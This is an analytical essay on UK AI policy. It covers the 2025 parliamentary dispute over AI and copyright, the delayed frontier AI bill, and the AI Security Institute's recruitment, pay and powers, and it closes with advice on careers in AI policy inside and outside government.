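By 4 June the whole bill was at risk, because a bill can fail if both houses insist on their positions and neither offers an alternative. Baroness Jones, the minister in the Lords, warned peers that they could lose new offences on intimate deepfakes and help for bereaved parents, according to Parallel Parliament's *Commons Reason* (2025). Kidron replied that the Commons could still accept her amendment or propose something else. The Commons offered concessions on 10 June, the Lords accepted them the next day, and the bill became law on 19 June.

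Peers could have continued to resist, because the Parliament Acts, which let the Commons override the Lords after a delay, do not apply to bills that start in the Lords, as this one did. Ministers would have had to begin again with a new bill. But peers generally accept that elected MPs should win in the end, and Kidron needed votes from peers who held that view. In the last debate, Viscount Camrose, the former AI minister, now speaking for the Conservative opposition, criticised the government's "stubborn mismanagement" but said his party had always wanted to avoid a long dispute, according to Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025).

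### How well the case fits Dunt's account

The Commons behaved much as Dunt would predict. Kidron said MPs on all sides, including Labour, had spoken up for her proposals, yet the government won every vote. Labour peers also behaved as he describes. The party had about 200 members in the Lords, but ministers never got more than 126 votes on these amendments, so many Labour peers must have stayed away.

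Dunt's view of delegated legislation fits this case less well. He says ministers always want open-ended powers, but here they turned down a power to make rules about AI. Lord Forsyth, a Conservative, asked why they would not take a power they could choose to use later. Jones said their existing powers were enough. It is easy to see why ministers resisted Kidron's first two versions, which would have forced them to act and specified what the rules had to contain, but Forsyth's suggestion would have left them free to do nothing.

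The case also complicates Dunt's praise for expert peers. Kidron had made films, and Lord Berkeley, who proposed the final attempt at a disclosure rule, declared an interest as a composer. Dunt values crossbenchers because they don't answer to party whips, but a peer who is independent of a party can still favour their own profession. The press also covered the dispute, and the law firm Hogan Lovells noted that well-known entertainers supported the campaign. Ministers may have found it harder to give way in public, which would fit Dunt's argument about secrecy, but they also disagreed with Kidron about the policy.

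The Lords won some concessions, but the Act does not require AI companies to disclose anything. The government had to publish its two documents within nine months instead of 12, and give Parliament a progress statement within six. Its report also had to cover enforcement, including by a regulator, and AI systems developed abroad. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, acknowledged the peers' influence on an earlier set of offers when a Conservative MP raised it, according to Lewis (2025), in *DSIT*.

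Ministers published both documents on 18 March 2026, just as the nine months ran out. They no longer preferred the opt-out plan, but the law firm Osborne Clarke noted that they had kept every option open and wanted more evidence on transparency and enforcement. Peers may deserve some credit for the change, but ministers had good reason to make it anyway. The consultation had drawn more than 11,500 responses, and the vast majority of the creative industries had rejected the plan, according to SCL's *UK government issues report on AI and copyright* (2026).

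Progress since then has been slow. Phelan's petition, *Protect creators' rights*, called for the disclosure duty that Kidron had wanted, and in August 2026 the government replied that it would look at best practice. In October Dinenage, who now chairs the Commons committee on culture and digital policy, wrote to a minister at the culture department (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026). She asked which minister was now responsible for AI and copyright, since DSIT no longer existed, and when ministers would start the consultation on digital replicas (AI copies of a person's face or voice) that they had planned for the summer.

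### The AI bill promised in 2024

Parliament could argue about copyright because it had a bill to amend. It had no bill on the most powerful AI models, although Labour's 2024 manifesto had promised binding rules for the few companies that develop them. In the King's Speech that July, which sets out the government's plans for the coming session, ministers said they would seek to legislate. By June 2025 Jones was telling peers that the government was "looking at the case" for a broader AI law, and Camrose complained that the bill would be at least a year late.

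In autumn 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both houses, made 20 recommendations on AI law. According to Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI*, the committee wants AI developers, as well as the organisations that use their systems, to be legally required to check for risks. It also wants to ban systems that infer people's emotions. The government had two months to reply, until about the start of December. The committee was still asking for basic duties on developers more than two years after the King's Speech, so ministers had evidently not yet put them into law.

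Dunt says little about ministers failing to introduce a bill. He wants Parliament to examine bills properly, but neither expert peers nor a good select committee can make the government bring one forward.

### Influence that the votes do not show

The political scientists Meg Russell and Daniel Gover think that critics like Dunt underestimate Parliament. For *Legislation at Westminster* (2017), they studied 12 government bills from 2005 to 2012, analysed more than 4,000 amendments and interviewed over 120 people. Almost all government amendments passed and almost all others failed, much as Dunt would expect. But when Russell and Gover traced the origins of the government's amendments, they found that most of the substantial ones responded to pressure from MPs or peers.

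They also found that many failed amendments had served their purpose. Members often propose an amendment only to make a minister explain a clause or promise to reconsider it. Ministers may also drop an idea before publishing a bill because they expect trouble over it, and that doesn't appear in voting records.

Dunt partly agrees, saying that ministers rewrite peers' amendments as their own. The 2025 Act is another example. None of Kidron's amendments survived, but ministers would probably not have offered a shorter deadline or a progress statement without her. These concessions would count as parliamentary influence under Russell and Gover's method, though they changed only what ministers had to publish and placed no new duties on AI companies.

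Their findings may also make today's Commons look stronger than it is. Labour won a majority of 66 in 2005, and the coalition that followed had to keep two parties together. Labour won a majority of 174 in 2024, so its ministers have less reason to fear their own MPs.

### The case that ministers have too little power

Other critics of British government think ministers face too many obstacles. One is Sam Bowman, whom Wiblin interviewed about planning shortly before speaking to Dunt. In *Foundations* (2024), an essay with Ben Southwood and Samuel Hughes, Bowman argues that Britain has made it far too hard to build homes, transport links and power stations. The planning documents for one road tunnel under the Thames ran to 360,000 pages, and the application alone cost nearly £300 million. On this view, a government can win every Commons vote and still achieve little because consultations,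 regulators and court cases hold it up.

Dunt could reply with Freedman's argument that the courts have taken on more work because the Commons does its own so badly. If so, better scrutiny would mean that fewer laws end up in court. Freedman gives the example of recent asylum laws, which outsiders could see would not work. Goodman also warns against simply forcing bills through faster, which he thinks produces very bad laws.

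This works less well for planning. Many of the delays come from duties to consult people and protect the environment, and Parliament created those duties on purpose. Closer scrutiny might have revealed the delays they would cause. But Dunt particularly admires the scientists and lawyers who work on environmental bills in the Lords, and they might have made the duties stricter.

Wiblin raised a related worry with Dunt, that more independent MPs might block everything until they got money for their constituencies. Dunt admitted he could not prove otherwise, but pointed out that select committees had attracted MPs who wanted to cooperate and then made them more willing to vote against the government.

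Consultation slowed a decision on AI and copyright, and 15 months after it opened, ministers still had not chosen a policy. Jones told peers that ministers could not prejudge the responses, but Forsyth observed that the government had not seemed to apply this principle when it put VAT on school fees. Ministers had a large majority and could have decided sooner, so the delay was largely their own choice.

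## Working on AI policy inside government

Dunt accepts that the civil service will never pay as well as big technology companies, but he told 80,000 Hours that many specialists would work for it anyway if it offered "a respectable salary". The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests and studies advanced AI models, is a good test of that claim because it competes for staff with the companies that make those models.

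### Can government hire specialists?

The institute began in 2023 as a taskforce with an initial £100 million. Its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, found that the department had one full-time researcher with experience of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. That November the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* made it responsible for testing models, doing research and sharing the results, but not for regulation. The government promised to continue the taskforce's annual funding until 2030 if the institute could show it still needed the money. In February 2025, Kyle (2025) told a select committee chair that he had changed the institute's name to reflect its focus on security risks, such as biological weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud.

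Civil servants normally get their jobs through open competition, which can take months, whereas leading AI specialists expect to start about a week after applying. The law lets the Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service recruitment, exempt some posts. *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes how the institute asked the Commission for help in 2024. The Commission agreed to approve types of role in advance, so that the institute could hire a small number of people for them after several technical and behavioural interviews. It later raised the limit and offered the same arrangement to other organisations.

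The institute also pays researchers far more than their grade normally allows. The rates below come from the AI Security Institute's job advert *Research Scientist* and a fuller advert that taffin.tech reposted.

| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £35,720 | £29,280 to £39,280 | £65,000 to £75,000 |
| 4 | £42,495 | £42,505 to £52,505 | £85,000 to £95,000 |
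| 5 | £55,805 | £49,195 to £59,195 | £105,000 to £115,000 |
| 6 | £68,770 | £56,230 to £66,230 | £125,000 to £135,000 |
| 7 | £68,770 | £76,230 | £145,000 |

The allowance reverses the incentive Dunt complains about. If the base salaries are close to ordinary civil service pay, a Level 4 researcher on £90,000 who accepted a promotion to a general policy job would lose about £34,000 a year. The institute can also give its best researchers a rise without increasing their base salary, as it does at Level 7. Dunt wants something similar across the civil service, so that people can earn more without becoming managers.

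The allowance doesn't count towards a pension, whereas the AI Security Institute contributes 28.97% of base salary to staff pensions, about £16,000 at Level 5. Only technical staff get the allowance, so policy officials at the institute still have the usual reasons to leave. Senior pay also seems unsettled. The institute's job advert *AISI Pay and Reward Lead* asked for someone who could bring "clarity and momentum" to it.

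The evidence mostly supports Dunt on hiring. The AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, and its research leaders have included people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Salary was only part of the attraction, since the institute also offers early access to unreleased models, plenty of computing power and the chance to publish. Few other government employers could match that, so a health or transport department paying the same might attract fewer people.

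The evidence on keeping them is weaker. The exemptions from open competition are meant for fixed periods, and a staff turnover rate would be better evidence than a few names. Still, Geoffrey Irving has left his post as chief scientist, Yarin Gal has left his as a research director, and Jade Leung stepped down as chief technology officer in September. The institute's top leadership has also changed at least twice, from founding director Ollie Ilott to interim director Adam Beaumont, who came from the intelligence agency GCHQ, and then to Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who now lead it together.

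The AI Security Institute has kept producing research through these changes. *Science* published the institute's experiments on how chatbots persuade people. In 2026 the institute compared the hacking abilities of closed models with those of open-weight models, which anyone can download. It found that the best open models performed about as well as closed ones released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months, so governments now have less time to prepare before a dangerous ability becomes widely available.

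The AI Security Institute cannot make a company hand over a model for testing. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether it would get legal powers, Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied for the government that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) still listed the lack of powers over model access among ten gaps in Britain's defences. The institute therefore depends on the goodwill of the companies it examines, and Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described its position as delicate while calls for regulation grow.

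That may change. In October ministers proposed adding a clause to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems (Smith 2026, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*). Smith thinks the clause would give ministers very broad discretion, which is Dunt's usual complaint about such powers.

### The routes in

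The institute is only one place to work on AI policy, and most jobs elsewhere in government and Parliament do not require technical training.

| Route | Main work | Usual time in post | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy official | Develops options for ministers and instructs the lawyers who draft bills | Often 18 months to two years | Probably near the base salaries above |
| Technical specialist | Tests models and explains the results | Often a fixed term | £65,000 to £145,000 at the institute |
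| Minister's private office | Runs the minister's papers, diary and contact with officials | One to two years | Normal pay for the grade, sometimes with an allowance |
| Special adviser | Gives political advice and negotiates for the minister | Until the minister leaves the post | The government publishes pay bands |
| Select committee staff | Find witnesses and draft questions and reports | Can outlast ministers and MPs | Parliament's own pay scales |
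| MP's or peer's staff | Research, speeches and amendments | Depends on one employer | An independent body sets scales for MPs' staff; peers get no staff budget |

Policy officials have steady influence because they decide which options reach the minister, though several managers may rewrite their advice first. They also spend much of their time negotiating with other parts of government. For example, four bodies, including the institute, the National Cyber Security Centre and the culture department, jointly issued the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). An official working on a package like that may find that their contacts in the other three bodies have all been replaced since the previous package.

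Technical specialists have knowledge that ministers need, but are seldom present when ministers make decisions. During the Kabul evacuation, the Foreign Office had research analysts, but the team choosing whom to evacuate could not reach them. AI researchers could face the same problem, particularly now that the institute is part of the Cabinet Office while other departments handle online safety and research funding.

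Staff in a minister's private office get a much better view of decisions. They prepare the red box, the case of papers that the minister takes home in the evening. Dunt calls this a stupid way to run a country, because a minister may open the box after 20 meetings, dinner and a couple of glasses of wine. The papers are often so hard to follow that officials have to arrange a meeting to explain them. He thinks a five-minute talk with a few visual aids would work better. Someone in an AI minister's office could arrange such talks with the institute's researchers, though that is an inference from Dunt's complaint. The job teaches people more about how ministers decide than about AI. Dunt says it tends to attract humanities graduates who will accept modest pay for interesting work, often because their parents helped them buy a home.

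Special advisers are closer still, and their jobs are the least secure. Technology secretaries lasted less than 14 months on average, so an adviser who arrived and left with one would barely have had time to learn the subject. But the experience can be useful later. De Zoete advised Rishi Sunak on AI before running the institute. Dunt also points out that party leaders like to find parliamentary seats for former advisers, whom they already know.

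Committee staff are better protected from reshuffles, and they can help produce reports such as *Guardrails for growth*. But ministers can ignore these reports, and reorganisations affect committees too. *Guardrails for growth* came from the committee that oversees the business department, while the institute answers to the Cabinet Office.

Dunt says MPs have no officials to help them understand legislation and rely on pressure groups with their own agendas. He wants Parliament to have something like the Congressional Budget Office, whose staff explain financial bills to American politicians. His account suggests that until it does, a researcher who can explain what a clause on AI would do may matter more to an MP than their junior title implies. But MPs spend about half their time on constituents' problems, and their staff do much of that work, which leaves them less time for legislation.

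### What Dunt's observations suggest

Advice has the most effect before the government publishes a bill. Dunt thinks ministers see any change after that as a defeat, whereas nobody feels their status is at stake during drafting. Drafters also need precise answers. In Dunt's example, if a department wants to stop people getting too close to military sites, the drafter has to ask whether "close" means five metres and whether it covers someone flying a drone.

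For AI, this implies that officials should work out their definitions before a minister asks for a bill. They would need to decide, for example, whether a law on frontier models covers a model that a company uses only internally. Baroness Kidron's campaign on copyright suggests that it is much harder to start once ministers have a bill to defend.

Dunt also describes the official who stays in one job and becomes the person everyone depends on. A minister who walks around the department rather than waiting for papers may discover that all the interesting parts of the reports come from one man who has not had a pay rise in 15 years. Such officials know that staying damages their careers, and after that long, colleagues assume something must be wrong with them. AI policy is new enough that someone might become this person in three or four years. This is an inference, and it assumes the official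 keeps learning, because knowledge of 2023's models is not much use now.

Dunt suggests that MPs choose one subject early and tell the whips that they will vote independently on it but loyally on everything else. Whips can tolerate this because it does not signal a wider rebellion, and because an MP they expel from the party may vote against them every time. An MP could presumably choose AI, and a researcher could help them build the necessary expertise. But AI would be hard to separate from other subjects, because votes on it might also concern policing, copyright or the health service.

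Michael Barber's two rules at the delivery unit, to be honest in plain language and to leave the relationship better than before, also had a political purpose. He told Dunt that earlier advisers who shouted at people used up the prime minister's power, while he wanted to add to it. The rules may not fully explain the unit's results, because Blair's government was also spending far more on public services.

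The AI Taskforce might use the same rules when a department's AI project is going badly, though again Dunt does not make this connection. An official could tell the department plainly that its system makes too many errors, then offer an engineer to help fix it. The institute would find the rules harder to follow with AI companies, because it needs their cooperation and may feel pressure to be less honest to protect the relationship.

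### An official considers a promotion

Suppose a policy official has worked on frontier AI for two years and earns £42,495, the base salary at Level 4. Another department offers the official a promotion to a pensions team at £55,805. If neither salary changes, the new job would pay £39,930 more before tax over three years, plus about £11,600 in pension contributions, so staying would cost the official roughly £51,500.

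Dunt says ministers need about two years to master a subject. If the same is true of officials, this one would spend two of the next three years learning about pensions and be fully useful for one, whereas they would be useful for all three if they stayed. If they left, the AI team would hire a replacement, who would also need two years to become competent, so the team gains about two years of expert work if the official stays. On these rough assumptions, the official gives up around £26,000 for each of those two years.

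That is a lot to ask of someone who earns £42,495. Staying may be worth it if the government is about to draft an AI bill and few colleagues understand the subject. It makes much less sense if the team has no important decisions ahead, or if the replacement comes from the institute and already knows the field. The official should first look for a promotion within AI policy. If one came up after a year, waiting for it would cost only about £17,000, and the official's knowledge would still be useful in the new job.

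### Other advice and first-hand accounts

80,000 Hours has long recommended AI policy as a career, and it treats government as one option alongside research institutes, companies and campaign groups. It puts more weight than Dunt does on whether a job suits the person and on career capital, meaning skills, contacts and reputation that are useful later. This can justify changing jobs more often. A year in a private office might be excellent career capital for a 25-year-old, even though Dunt would see another official leaving before learning the subject. The two views are easier to reconcile if people move around early in their careers and then settle on a subject.

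People who have worked at the institute tend to praise it. Irving described finding it "extremely motivating" to do technical work alongside policy experts and civil servants, and Gal wrote that it was at the centre of the action. Both remarks come from the institute's recruitment page, which is unlikely to publish criticism, and both men have since left those posts. Sam Freedman's account of rushing an education bill through Parliament and Raphael Marshall's evidence on Kabul are much less flattering about government. Neither man was working on AI, but both were describing the wider system the institute has to work within.

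### The case for staying outside

Reorganisations can undo an official's work. When DSIT closed, the crossbencher Lionel Tarassenko told peers that the new arrangements would take 12 months to settle, which he equated to three generations of frontier models, Computer Weekly reported. At the end of November, four months after DSIT was abolished, the institute's website still described it as part of the department. However, the institute's research has continued under three prime ministers and through a change of name and a move between departments. Reorganisations also disrupt the work of outsiders, who have to find new contacts whenever officials move.

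Officials must also carry out policies they disagree with. A researcher who joined the AI Safety Institute to study a broad range of harms might not have welcomed its turn towards security in 2025, and a civil servant who wants binding rules on AI companies has spent two years working for ministers who kept postponing them. Officials can argue against a decision before ministers make it, whereas outsiders often learn of it only afterwards. That is a good enough reason to stay for someone who thinks a policy is too weak, but someone who thinks it is doing serious harm should probably leave.

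Outside experts can criticise ministers in public, work with any party and choose their own subject. Marshall had to give up his Foreign Office career to tell the public what he had seen. Kidron was freer than any official to fight the government over copyright. But outsiders usually cannot test a model before its release or see the advice ministers receive, and the Commons can vote down their proposals, as it did with Kidron's.

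People can also move between the two. The Cabinet Office says Leung remains the institute's vice-chair while taking up a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. Such moves carry a risk for the public, because former officials can sell what they learned in government. In a letter published by UK Parliament, a Commons committee raised concerns about Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, taking a global lobbying role.
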